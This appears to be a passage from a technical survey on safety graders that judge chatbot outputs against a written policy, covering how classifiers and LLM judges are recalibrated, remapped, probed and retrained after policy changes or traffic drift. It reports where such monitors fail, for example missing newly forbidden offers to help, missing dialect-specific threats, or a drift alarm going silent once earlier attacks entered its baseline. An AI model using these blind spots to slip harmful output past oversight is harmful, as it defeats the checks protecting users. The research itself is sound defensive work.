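A model called NoteCap first turns the post into a short structured description that keeps the riskiest phrases word for word. Another model converts the description into an embedding, and the system retrieves the 16 most similar cases. Each case has its own similarity threshold and counts as a vote for its label only if the new post meets that threshold. Cases with subtle signs of risk get higher thresholds to avoid false flags on loosely related posts. The system picks the label with the most votes and sends a post with no votes to a person.

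When the policy changes, moderators use example posts and keywords to search the library for cases the change might affect, then correct the labels. Neither model needs retraining, because the descriptions and embeddings stay the same.

Lu and colleagues tested this on 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four risk levels. New exemptions, such as one for purely factual discussion of an individual, changed the labels of 10,000 posts. The table shows the averages over the four levels:

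| Method | Precision / recall, old policy | Precision / recall, new policy |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% |
| Class-RAG (classifier with retrieved examples) | 79.5% / 78.6% | 66.0% / 66.1% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B | 77.2% / 76.6% | 65.1% / 65.6% |

A fifth of the labels had changed, so the fine-tuned model fell about as much as it would if it kept applying the old policy. CaseLaw held up because it received corrected labels. Its library contained 40,000 cases, so about 8,000 needed new labels if the changes were spread evenly. Relabeling them would take about 57 hours at the *SORRY-Bench* annotators' rate of 140 labels an hour. CaseLaw needs no training after a policy change, but it can need far more human work than editing a paragraph of the policy.

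It also needs a large library from the start. The average F1 was 83.8% with 40,000 cases but only 64.0% with 1,000, and the developer in the running example has 400 labels. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, the lowest recall for any label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. Random traffic in the running example is also uneven, with nine safe outputs for every unsafe one, so the developer would have to add violations deliberately.

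For the change to version 2, the library would need cases that distinguish offers from refusals. An offer to help trick a colleague and a refusal to do so share a topic and most of their vocabulary. If their embeddings are close, stored refusals will count toward the grades of new offers, and stored offers toward the grades of new refusals.

### Whether verdicts follow the new text

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested this question on 13 model judges, ten of them general models and three fine-tuned for safety. They measured what they call steerability, the share of verdicts that change when the policy changes from $s$ to $s'$:

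$$\text{Steer} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f(x_i \mid s') \neq f(x_i \mid s)\}$$

Here $f(x_i \mid s)$ is the judge's verdict on text $x_i$ under policy $s$, and the term in the sum is 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 if they agree. A high value is not always good. Between versions 1 and 2 in the running example, a perfect grader would change only the 2% of its verdicts that the revision makes wrong. Alloula and colleagues therefore also compared the verdicts with the correct labels under the new policy.

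Those labels required no new annotation, because people had already marked the category and severity of each text, and a policy states which combinations are unsafe. If a new policy allows sexual content, for example, every text in that category becomes safe.

The researchers found that the judges were broadly not steerable. When the prompt told a judge to apply a definition that differed from what it had learned in training, its verdicts mostly stayed the same. The earlier test with reversed criteria for health conversations supports this finding.

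The judges could use new facts supplied in the prompt, but they did not readily apply a new definition of what is unsafe. When Alloula and colleagues explained recent slang and events in 194 English texts, the average F1 rose by 0.06, while irrelevant explanations made no notable difference. The researchers think safety training gives a model strong associations with familiar categories but none with words it has never seen. They therefore expected judges to follow a policy more readily if the verdicts were called "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe". CoPE's 0 and 1 labels may help it for the same reason, though nobody has isolated the effect.

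Most of these judges had no special training in following changed policies, so the result doesn't settle how graders like CoPE behave. SingGuard provides more direct evidence. Its makers tested 2,000 examples, 500 for each way in which a verdict can change or stay the same. The table compares the share of correct verdicts with that of a general model, Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Usual verdict → verdict under the active rules | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard, direct | SingGuard, with reasoning |
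|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe → unsafe | 52% | 76% | 76% |
| Safe → safe | 94% | 89% | 92% |
| Unsafe → safe | 74% | 68% | 72% |
| Safe → unsafe | 38% | 54% | 57% |

Training helped most where an active rule made the content unsafe. Across the four rows, SingGuard with reasoning has a recall of 66%, compared with 45% for the general model. Its over-flagging rate is 18%, compared with 16%, so it did not get better at passing content that no active rule forbids. The change to version 2 is an example of the case in the last row, where SingGuard still passed 43% of newly forbidden content.

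Reasoning raised the average only from 72% to 74% and increased the time per example from 0.43 to 7.28 seconds. Grading 50,000 outputs one at a time would take about 101 hours with reasoning and six without. A mixed mode, which uses reasoning only when the model's confidence in its first verdict is low, came within half a percentage point of full reasoning at 0.67 seconds per example.

Graders should also keep their verdicts the same when the owners only reword the policy. CoPE, DynaGuard and SingGuard were all trained on paraphrased rules, which should help, but none of the figures above measures how often rewording alone changes a verdict. This matters when a policy change should affect few verdicts. If rewording alters 5% of verdicts at random, it changes 2,500 of the 50,000 outputs' verdicts, making it hard to pick out the 1,000 that version 2 should change.

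### A minimal test with twenty outputs

The developer in the running example can test a policy-reading grader before relying on it. The test needs ten outputs whose correct verdict changes between the two versions of the policy and ten whose correct verdict stays the same.

The first ten are bare offers to help with harmful requests, including the reply about the password trick. They are safe under version 1 and unsafe under version 2. About 1,000 of the 50,000 outputs are of this kind, so a search for phrases such as "glad to help" should find enough candidates for the owners to check. The other ten are chosen to expose particular mistakes:

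- Four contain harmful detail and are unsafe under both versions.
- Two are refusals of harmful requests, which share a topic with the offers.
- Two are friendly offers to help with harmless tasks, such as baking bread.
- Two discuss a harmful topic for a good purpose, such as the leaflet on spotting phishing.

The grader judges all twenty outputs under each version, and an output counts as passed only if both verdicts are right. Three hypothetical graders might do as follows:

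| Grader | Changing outputs passed | Stable outputs passed | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies version 1 whatever the text says | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 30 of 40 |
| Flags every offer of help under version 2 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 38 of 40 |
| Applies the new clause only to some offers | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 36 of 40 |

On random traffic, the grader that ignores the text would still be right on 98% of outputs under version 2 if it made no other mistakes, but here it fails every output whose correct verdict changes. The grader that flags every offer has the most correct verdicts, but its two errors matter because friendly offers to help with harmless tasks are probably common in a chatbot's traffic, and it would flag them all.

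A grader is unlikely to pass both versions by luck. If it flags an output with probability $p$ regardless of the policy, it passes a changing output with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25. Its chance of passing six or more of the ten is then at most about 2%, so even the third grader in the table is almost certainly responding to the policy text.

A perfect result is less conclusive, because a grader that passes only 75% of such outputs on average would still pass all ten about 6% of the time. The test can quickly rule out a grader that does not follow the policy, but measuring recall on the new clause takes more labels.

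The developer should then run the twenty outputs under a reworded version 2 with the same meaning. Any changed verdict is an error. If the grader writes out its reasoning, running the same text twice also helps, since its verdicts can vary between runs.

If the grader misses some of the offers, the developer can make the clause more explicit or add an example to the policy and try again. After several attempts, though, the developer will have fitted the wording to these twenty outputs, so the final check needs new ones.

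## How a trained grader is corrected after a change

When a small grader can't read the policy, or reads it without following it, the developer has to correct the grader itself. There are five parts the developer can adjust. Those further down this table can mend more kinds of change but usually need more labels:

| Part adjusted | What it can mend | What it cannot mend |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A stricter or looser line on something the grader already measures | A wrong order of scores |
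| Map from score to probability | Scores that no longer match frequencies after a traffic shift | A wrong order of scores |
| Map from the grader's categories to human ones | Categories that people now judge differently | Safe and unsafe outputs mixed within one category |
| Learned prompt or correcting layer | Often a new clause, if the model already picks up the relevant features | Distinctions the model does not represent |
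| Weights | In principle, any change | Gaps or errors in the new labels |

### Moving the threshold

Suppose the owners keep version 1 but decide that vague tips, which they used to allow, now count as harmful detail. The small grader probably already scores vague tips above harmless replies and below full instructions, so lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 may be enough. The developer can also move the threshold when the consequences of errors change, for example to raise recall after a serious miss. In both cases, a few dozen labels are enough to set the new threshold.

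Changing the threshold can't make the grader follow version 2, because it doesn't change the order of the scores. Version 2 needs the bare offer to help with the password trick to score above both a refusal to help with it and the bread recipe. In the logistic regression with four concepts, the offer scores 0.35, the refusal has the same marks and the same score, and the recipe scores 0.38. Any threshold low enough to flag the offer therefore also flags the other two.

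### Rescaling the scores

A traffic shift can leave the order of the scores intact but make them wrong as probabilities. The usual repair is Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$g(s) = \sigma\!\left(a \log\frac{s}{1-s} + b\right), \qquad a > 0$$

Here $s$ is the old score and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from logistic regression. A larger $a$ spreads the scores out, and $b$ moves them all up or down. The developer picks the values of $a$ and $b$ that give the lowest loss on labelled outputs from the new traffic.

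For example, a score of 0.8 from a calibration set that was half unsafe corresponded to a 31% chance of a violation in traffic that was 10% unsafe. Platt scaling makes this correction with $a = 1$ and $b = -\log 9$, or about −2.2. Temperature scaling, the one-number method that Hu used, can't make it because it fixes $b$ at zero, which keeps every score on the same side of 0.5. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) points out that, with a threshold of 0.5, temperature scaling therefore can't help a grader that gives different verdicts on paraphrases of the same text.

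*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods on small models that state their confidence in an answer. For Gemma 3 1B on ARC, a set of science questions, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 0.687 to 0.262, and Platt scaling cut it to 0.030. Temperature scaling can't lower a high confidence below 0.5, so a model that is right about a quarter of the time keeps an error of about 0.25. Isotonic regression, a third method that fits a rising step function instead of a curve, also improved calibration but merged an average of 20 distinct confidence levels into five. A developer who sends only doubtful outputs to a large model would then have few cut-offs to choose from.

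Platt scaling can't teach the grader a new clause either. It applies a strictly increasing map, which keeps the scores in the same order (Afrin and Shihab, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, 2026), so the bread recipe still scores above the bare offer whatever values the developer chooses for $a$ and $b$.

### Remapping the grader's categories

Some graders return one of several categories, and people may use the same categories differently. Van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, fit a translation from one to the other. They write each grader category as a row of zeros with a single 1, do the same for each human label, and compute

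$$\widehat{W} = (Z^\top Z + \lambda I)^{-1} Z^\top Y$$

where $Z$ holds the grader's categories, $Y$ the human labels, and $\lambda$ is a tiny constant. For a new item, they take the human label with the highest value in the row for the grader's category. Because each item has exactly one category, the formula is simpler than it looks. The entry for a category and a label is almost exactly the share of items in that category that people gave that label, so the method replaces each category with the most common human label for it.

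Remapping models' labels to match a person's was tested with three large models on 29 tasks, using up to 100 labelled examples per task. In one task, a nurse sorted replies to medical questions and often chose "not medical" where the models chose "non-serious". Remapping raised agreement with the nurse from 6–11% to 68–80%, and one or two examples per category gave most of that gain. Putting one example of each human label in the prompt barely helped on average across the tasks.

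Remapping improved agreement by 142% on average, but about four fifths of that average comes from two tasks where the models started near zero. On these two, the nurse's task and a rating of how fluent summaries are, agreement rose from under 5% to about 80%. On some other tasks, remapping changed nothing or made agreement slightly worse.

A useless grader can also reach high agreement after remapping. When the models rated the risk of medical questions, they agreed with people on 40%, 43% and 21% of items before remapping and about 85% afterwards. Such similar results after remapping suggest that the map gave nearly every item the most common human label. If 10% of outputs are unsafe, a safety grader could likewise reach 90% agreement by passing everything.

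With two categories, "safe" and "unsafe", the map can only keep both, swap them, pass everything or flag everything. After the change to version 2, over 95% of the outputs that the small grader passes are still safe, so the map leaves the grader's verdicts as they are. Remapping would work if the grader had a separate category for bare offers to help with harmful requests, because the developer could change that category from "safe" to "unsafe" with very few labels.

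Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *SLMEval*, also correct a small model's scores with a few human judgments, but they give weights to the AI systems under comparison. The small model reads responses from systems $i$ and $j$ and gives them scores $S_{ij}$ and $S_{ji}$. System $i$ wins if

$$p_i S_{ij} > p_j S_{ji}$$

The weights $p$ are positive and sum to 1. The method picks the most even (highest-entropy) weights that fit people's stated preferences between systems.

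Daynauth and colleagues tested SLMEval on two features of a to-do list app, with 360 human comparisons for each. Its Spearman correlation with human rankings was 0.48 for morning pep talks and 0.57 for suggestions on organizing tasks. The correlations for G-Eval, a widely used method based on GPT-4, were 0.41 and −0.55. On a public benchmark, SLMEval picked the better response 58.8% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a GPT-4 method that cost 30 times as much.

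These weights are of little use for correcting a safety grader. If system A has a weight of 0.6 and system B has a weight of 0.4, a response from A with a score of 6 ranks above one from B with a score of 8, whatever the responses contain. The correction applies the same weight to a bare offer and a refusal from the same system, and a new version of the chatbot has no weight until people have compared it with other systems.

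### Learning a prompt from labels

A soft prompt is a short series of learned vectors that the developer puts in front of the text a model reads. The model processes them like words, although they don't correspond to any. Training adjusts these vectors but not the model's weights. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, used 32 vectors. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 4,096 numbers per vector, that makes about 131,000 trainable numbers.

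Janusko and colleagues trained soft prompts on 9,615 chatbot replies from online shopping conversations. Three people had rated each reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization, and the label was the rounded average. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, but also counts near misses as partial agreement. In all 12 combinations of four models and three qualities, a soft prompt with a short written rubric agreed with people more closely than the rubric alone. Qwen 3.5 9B with soft prompts also agreed with people more closely than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did on all three qualities.

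The short rubric was a very weak baseline for some models. With it, Llama 3.1 8B had an alpha of −0.54 on toxicity, partly because the model applied the scale backwards, and reversing its scores would have raised alpha to 0.39. Giving the model the annotators' guideline raised alpha to 0.64, and a soft prompt raised it to about 0.75. The developer should therefore try a fuller written policy before training anything.

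A soft prompt can change how a model weighs its input, so it could in principle teach the model a new clause. But Janusko and colleagues fitted theirs to one existing set of ratings and never changed the policy. They also used almost 29,000 human judgments, three for each of 9,615 replies, which would take about 206 hours at the *SORRY-Bench* annotators' pace. That is far more than the developer in the running example can collect. If a teacher model supplied the labels instead, the developer could store one soft prompt for each policy version and grade the same outputs under each.

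### Regime-Conditional Verification

A correcting layer changes some of a grader's verdicts without changing the grader itself. *LiSA* (2026) builds such a layer from errors that users report. It turns the reports into broad rules, adds narrow rules where similar cases have conflicting labels, and applies a broad rule only when enough reports support it. Relying on user reports is a weakness for safety work, because a user who wanted a phishing message is unlikely to report that the grader missed it.

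Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, train the layer on labels that follow the developer's policy. It consists of two linear probes on the grader's own activations, one for outputs that the grader passed and one for outputs that it flagged. For an output with verdict $y$ and activations $z$, the matching probe estimates the probability that the verdict is right:

$$c_y(z) = \sigma\big(a_y\, w_y^\top z + b_y\big)$$

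Each of the two verdicts has its own weights $w_y$ and Platt numbers $a_y$ and $b_y$. If $c_y(z)$ is below 0.5, the layer flips the verdict. For example, the small grader passes the offer to help with the password trick. If the probe for passed outputs gives that verdict a 30% chance of being right under version 2, the layer changes it to "unsafe".

Sandoval and Topcu use one probe to correct passes and another to correct flags. Different features may reveal when the grader has passed a violation and when it has flagged a harmless output, and a single probe would have to use the same weights for both. Separate probes agreed with the policy labels better than a single probe did in all 60 paired comparisons. Also giving each verdict its own Platt scaling parameters made almost no difference, so the benefit comes from the separate weights.

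They tested the layer on three classifiers and two public datasets. GPT-5-Nano applied the written policy to every item, and its verdicts served as the standard for both training and testing:

| Classifier and dataset | Agreement with the standard | Missed unsafe items caught | Over-flagging rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
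| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 92.3% → 94.3% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8% → 93.3% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

Agreement rose in all six pairs, and the layer caught between 0.29 and 0.81 of the unsafe items the classifiers had missed. However, each run used 80% of the dataset to train and calibrate the layer, which was about 13,000 labeled items for PKU-SafeRLHF and 9,400 for WildGuardMix. A large model can supply that many labels cheaply, but a budget of 400 human labels would be far too small.

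Sandoval and Topcu also tried a version that used only the classifier's score, which amounts to setting a new threshold for each verdict. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it caught 22% of the violations that Llama Guard had missed, while the full layer caught 70%. Many of those violations had confident "safe" scores, so a new threshold could not separate them from harmless outputs. The full layer needs access to the classifier's activations, which a developer who rents a grader through an API usually doesn't have.

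The policy in these tests included a clause on agreeing to help, which matches the one added in version 2 of the running example. Llama Guard 3 and Beaver had never trained on such a clause, and on PKU-SafeRLHF their recall for it was about 12 points lower than for the clauses they had trained on. The layer reduced that gap to 1.8 points or less. On WildGuardMix, the layer also raised recall on the new clause, but a gap remained. WildGuard had trained on this kind of violation and already caught 91% of it on PKU-SafeRLHF, and the layer did not improve its recall.

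For Beaver, the layer caught about the same share of missed violations under the new clause as under the others. Recall rose more on the new clause mainly because Beaver had missed more of those violations. Llama Guard had a small extra gain on the new clause, but only on PKU-SafeRLHF. The layer can still help a developer by bringing a neglected clause close to the level of the rest, but the evidence covers just one clause.

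**One model as the standard.** GPT-5-Nano agreed with the datasets' human labels on 92% of PKU-SafeRLHF items and 93% of WildGuardMix items. When Sandoval and Topcu scored the corrected verdicts against those labels, agreement improved in four of the six pairs and fell in two. WildGuard's fell from 98.7% to 95.7% on WildGuardMix, the dataset it was made with. They describe the changes as movement towards GPT-5-Nano's own level. A classifier that already agrees with people more than GPT-5-Nano does can therefore agree with them less after correction. Some of the loss may be legitimate, because the human labels did not come from the same written policy.

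### An alarm without labels, and the repairs that follow

The same probes can warn of a traffic shift. The system counts how many outputs have an estimated chance of a correct verdict below 0.5, and how many have one below 0.95. It compares these counts with their usual rates in 2,000 earlier outputs, separately for passed and flagged outputs. Each count feeds a running total:

$$G_n = \max\!\left(0,\; G_{n-1} + \log\frac{P_1(e_n)}{P_0(e_n)}\right)$$

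Here $e_n$ records whether output $n$ is below the cut-off, $P_0$ is the probability of that record at the usual rate, and $P_1$ is its probability at a higher rate the developer wants to detect. If the usual rate is 5% and the higher one 10% (invented figures), each output below the cut-off adds 0.69 to the total and every other output subtracts 0.05. The total stays near zero in normal traffic but climbs if the higher rate persists, and the alarm goes off when it passes a set limit.

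To simulate drift, Sandoval and Topcu took ten categories of harm that the probes had not been trained on, such as fraud and disinformation. They mixed one category at a time into WildGuardMix traffic graded by Llama Guard 3, raising the category's share steadily from zero to 30%. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%. It also went off in 14 of 90 runs on unchanged traffic. A standard test that compares distributions of the classifier's scores detected the drift in all 100 runs, slightly later and with no false alarms, so the probes are not essential for detection. Neither method would detect a policy change if the traffic stayed the same.

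After an alarm, the developer labels 300 outputs from the new mix, refits the probes, and tests them on 300 others. The repair passes if, compared with before the drift, recall is down by no more than 5 points and the over-flagging rate is up by no more than 5 points. If it fails, the developer can add 300 labels at a time, up to 1,200, before fine-tuning the classifier. In a separate set of 100 simulated episodes, 79 passed within this budget. The median number of labels used across all 100 episodes was 600, including the test labels. With as many labels as the dataset could supply, 87 passed.

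The new probes had higher recall than the old ones in only 44 of the 79 episodes counted as repaired, the same recall in 27 and lower recall in 8. In many of the 35 without a gain, the old probes might have passed the same test. Recall measured on 300 labels also had a standard error of 3 to 7 points, so chance could easily decide whether a repair fell within the 5-point tolerance.

Sandoval and Topcu then ran five sequences of repairs, each starting with the last repair still in place. They made 12 successful repairs. Three sequences ended when a repair failed, and two ended when a new harm (material harm in one, fraud in the other) raised no alarm. After each repair, the system had added the latest harm to its baseline for normal traffic. By the end of those two sequences, earlier attacks made up 43% and 54% of that baseline, and the new attack no longer changed the counts. Without an alarm,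 the system received no new labels, so there was no way to check whether the grader was missing violations.

All of this drift was artificial, and real attackers may change several things at once or make changes much more gradually. The repair process also ran on only one classifier and one English dataset of single exchanges.

### Retraining the weights

The four-concept grader gives identical marks to a bare offer and a refusal, so no correcting layer that reads only those marks can separate them. A larger model may have the same problem with some distinctions. Retraining can teach it new features but usually takes a lot of data. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that the makers of widely used open safety classifiers fine-tuned them on about 10,000 to 87,000 examples.

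Few of those labels need to come from people. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system in which experts maintain a few hundred labelled examples, which they can update within hours of a policy revision. These examples calibrate a teacher model, which then trains the small grader. Because the teacher applies the policy consistently, it can also expose mistakes in the experts' labels and cases the policy doesn't cover.

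The developer must also remove or relabel old training examples that the revision affects. Suppose the original 5,000 training outputs include 100 bare offers labelled "safe" under version 1, and the developer adds 50 more labelled "unsafe" under version 2. If the grader can't tell the old offers from the new ones, it minimizes its loss by scoring them all at 50/150, or 0.33, so it passes every one even though the 50 new labels are correct.

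Retraining can also cause new errors. Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 once, after repeated repairs for disinformation had failed. With 480 labelled examples, its recall rose by about 6 points, but in four of five runs it flagged too many safe outputs to pass. Refitting the probes on the fine-tuned model fixed this. However, the original classifier with refitted probes also passed on a larger test set. The earlier repairs may therefore have failed only because the test set was small (300 labels), and the experiment does not show that fine-tuning was necessary.

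### When the old calibration no longer applies

A developer who corrects the flag rate for the grader's errors has to update that correction as well. With the chattier chatbot, a drop in specificity made the old correction report too many violations. A drop in recall makes it report too few. Suppose users start asking for kinds of harm that the small grader often misses, and its recall falls from 0.80 to 0.60 while its over-flagging rate stays at 5%. The true violation rate is now 15% (again an invented figure). The grader flags

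$$0.15 \times 0.60 + 0.85 \times 0.05 = 13.25\%$$

of all outputs. With the old recall, the correction gives

$$\frac{0.1325 - 0.05}{0.80 - 0.05} = 11\%$$

and with the new recall it would give 15%. The violation rate has risen from 9.3% to 15%, but the developer reports a rise of less than 2 points.

More labels from the old traffic would not help. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) notes that a larger calibration set would narrow its interval but would still rest on the assumption that error rates carry over to the new data. In simulations by Fiedler, applying the same correction to two AI systems made the comparison between them less accurate than the raw figures when the judge was much better at grading one system than the other. Prediction-powered inference stayed fairly accurate because it used labels from the systems it was measuring.

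The developer therefore needs some recent labels even when nothing seems wrong. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that, after launch, sends a random selection of each day's items to people for labeling. If the selection is small, the developer may be slow to detect a drop in recall. Suppose the original test had 30 unsafe outputs and a new random sample of 300 outputs has 45 unsafe ones. The measured change in recall then has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so even a fall from 0.80 to 0.60 is only just detectable.

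The audit by Afrin and Shihab tested whether score rescaling carries over from one kind of task to another. Thirteen model judges gave each answer a probability of being correct, in eight areas that included mathematics, summaries and computer code. The researchers fitted a rescaling in one area, applied it in another, and compared Brier scores before and after. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Across all judges and two sources of answers, they examined 1,176 transfers. The table covers the 448 in the main set:

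| Rescaling method | Labels used to fit it | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | One other area | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt | One other area | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature | All other areas | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature | 16 from the new area | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt | 16 from the new area | −0.136 | 12% |

Temperature scaling with 16 labels from the new area gave better results than any rescaling fitted elsewhere. Platt scaling transferred badly, although it was the better method in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral*. Its second fitted value depends partly on how often answers were right in the old area, and that rate may differ in the new one. Each fit also used only 24 labels, and a fifth of the Platt fits gave nearly the same score to every answer. With four stronger judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted elsewhere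 made 55% of transfers worse, probably because the judges' original scores were better.

Afrin and Shihab found that the gap in answer accuracy between the old and new areas, one measure of how much the judge's task has changed, only weakly predicted harm. They also explain why it can't be a reliable warning sign. Suppose half of the answers are right in the old area and in two new ones. In one new area, answers with a score of 0.75 are right 75% of the time, and in the other only 25% of the time. The accuracy gap is zero in both, but the old scores work only in the first. A formal test based on the gap never wrongly rejected a good rescaling, but with 1,024 labels it detected only 13% of the bad ones.

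Better probabilities can also lead to worse decisions if the threshold stays the same. In one test, a judge accepted an answer if its score was at least 0.5. Platt scaling pushed many scores below that threshold, which cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and raised the average loss from the judge's decisions from 0.507 to 0.728. After rescaling a grader's scores, the developer has to set the threshold again.

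None of the eight areas was safety grading, where 16 random labels may include too few violations. If 10% of the traffic is unsafe, a random sample of 16 outputs contains 1.6 violations on average, and about 19% of samples contain none. The developer would need a larger sample, or one with extra violations, weighted to match the real traffic.

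## Biases a small grader inherits

Refitting or retraining a small grader helps only if the new labels are right. An inherited bias is a systematic error that a small grader learns from its teacher model or its human labels. Let $y(x)$ be the right verdict on output $x$ (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe), $\bar t(x)$ the average label the teacher gives to outputs like $x$, and $q(x)$ the small grader's score. The small grader's error then has two parts:

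$$q(x) - y(x) = \big[q(x) - \bar t(x)\big] + \big[\bar t(x) - y(x)\big]$$

The first bracket is the small grader's failure to match the teacher's average label, and the second is the bias it inherits from the teacher. More teacher labels can reduce only the first.

Random mistakes by the teacher do little harm if there are enough labels. Suppose the teacher marks a random 10% of phishing messages as safe. The small grader trains on thousands of similar messages, 90% of them labeled unsafe, and learns to score them near 0.9. At a threshold of 0.5 it flags them all, so it is more accurate than its teacher on these messages.

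A small grader can also add errors of its own. In the CPU recipe, the student that only counted words and letters flagged about five times as many harmless prompts as its teacher, so most of its false flags can't have come from the teacher. To separate the two sources of error, a developer can run both models on the same human-labelled outputs and look for shared mistakes, which are probably inherited.

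A small grader can also inherit a bias when the policy changes. If the teacher keeps applying the definition it learned in training, as many of the judges tested by Alloula and colleagues did, the small grader will learn the old policy from the teacher's labels.

### A blind spot in one dialect

Suppose the 50,000 outputs in the running example contain 4,600 violations, and a tenth of these are in a dialect that the teacher understands poorly (the figures are invented):

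| | Violations | Teacher catches | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the dialect | 460 | 276 | 60% |
| All others | 4,140 | 3,726 | 90% |
| Total | 4,600 | 4,002 | 87% |

The teacher consistently misses certain kinds of violations written in dialect because it classifies some threatening expressions as harmless. A small grader that copies the teacher perfectly has a kappa of 1 with it and misses the same 184 violations. If the developer has the teacher label 50,000 outputs instead of 5,000, the small grader only learns to reproduce the same errors more precisely.

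An ordinary reference set would probably not reveal the problem either. Among 300 random outputs, about 28 are violations, and only three of those are in the dialect. A grader with 90% recall on the dialect would still miss at least one of the three about 27% of the time, so one miss is weak evidence of the problem.

Detecting this bias would require enough human labels to measure recall separately for the dialect. With 50 dialect violations, a recall of 60% has a standard error of 7 points, small enough to distinguish it from 90%. But finding 50 by random sampling would take about 5,400 labels. If a tenth of all outputs are in the dialect, labelling only those would still take about 540 labels, more than the developer's whole labelling budget.

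A cheaper test is to have speakers of the dialect rewrite 50 violations that people have already labelled, without changing the meaning. Both versions should get the same verdicts, so if the grader's recall is lower on the rewrites, the wording is probably the cause. This test would not show whether the grader misses violations on topics that come up only among the dialect's speakers.

The 87% recall also depends on who uses the chatbot. If the dialect's share of violations rose from 10% to 30%, the same grader's recall would fall to 81%.

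### Having the teacher estimate errors

In ordinary distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's outputs, so it also learns the teacher's bias. In *Residual-as-Teacher*, Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026) propose using the teacher to estimate the student's errors instead.

The method needs some labelled items, called source data, and unlabelled items from the traffic where the student will work, called target data. Each round has four steps:

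1. The student scores the labelled items, and the developer subtracts the right answers to get its errors.
2. The developer retrains the teacher to predict these errors from the inputs.
3. The teacher estimates the student's errors on the unlabelled items.
4. The developer subtracts a fraction $\eta$ of each estimate from the student's score and fits the student to the results.

For squared error, let $\mathcal{T}(v)$ be the teacher's estimates for the target data after it has been fitted to values $v$ on the source data. In ordinary distillation, the student learns the scores $\mathcal{T}(y)$. In Residual-as-Teacher, the scores it learns in round $k+1$ are

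$$f_k(\tilde x) - \eta\,\mathcal{T}\big(f_k(x) - y\big)$$

where $f_k$ is the current student, $x$ and $y$ are the labelled inputs and their answers, and $\tilde x$ are the unlabelled inputs.

A toy case shows why this helps. Suppose the teacher shrinks everything it estimates to 60% of its true size, and the right score for an output is 1. A student that matches the teacher learns 0.6 and stays there. With Residual-as-Teacher and $\eta = 1$, a student that starts at 0 has an error of −1. The teacher estimates −0.6, so the student moves to 0.6. Its error is now −0.4, the teacher estimates −0.24, and the student moves to 0.84. The next round takes it to about 0.94. The shrinkage slows convergence but doesn't prevent it, because each round removes 60% of the remaining error.

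The correction stops early if the teacher can't detect the error. In the dialect example, a teacher that can't tell threatening expressions from harmless ones couldn't predict which dialect outputs the small grader gets wrong. The labelled items also have to include errors of this kind, or the teacher can't learn to predict them.

Yamamoto and Wainwright proved that the difference can be large by constructing regression problems in which the teacher's bias stays fixed however much data it gets. The student that matches the teacher then keeps a constant error, even with the best possible tuning, while Residual-as-Teacher's error falls at the fastest rate any method can achieve. In one case covered by the theorem, eight times as many labelled items cut Residual-as-Teacher's squared error to about a quarter.

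They also compared Residual-as-Teacher with matching the teacher on ImageNette, a set of about 13,400 photographs in ten easily distinguished classes. The labelled photographs were clean, and the target photographs were pixelated or distorted to one of five levels. The teachers were small neural networks with a narrow first layer, which forced them to discard information. Matching the teacher gave slightly better results at low levels of distortion, but Residual-as-Teacher did better at high levels. For one type of distortion, its advantage was much larger with the more biased teacher.

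Nobody has yet shown that this works for language-model graders. The teachers in these experiments were quick to retrain in every round, but retraining a large language model each round would be expensive, and often impossible if the developer rents the model. Sandoval and Topcu's correcting layer is a similar but more practical method, which also uses labels to teach small probes where a grader goes wrong.

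### Correcting the teacher as the student learns

In *Iterative Calibration and Learning*, Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi (2026) still train the student to imitate a teacher, but they correct an adjustable copy of the teacher during training. In each round, the original teacher and the student each make a suggestion on a source item, and the method uses trusted feedback on one of the two suggestions to adjust the copy. It then moves the student closer to the adjusted copy on the target items, which need no feedback.

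Their example is a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts on eight items. The student is so simple that it can give only one score to the first four items and one to the last four. The teacher gives the ideal probability on six of the eight. It leans slightly towards "yes" on the other two, but the right answer is "yes" for only one of them. The best scores the student could give are 0.62 for the first group and 0.50 for the second. If it learns to match the teacher, it gives 0.58 and 0.57, which almost removes the difference between the groups.

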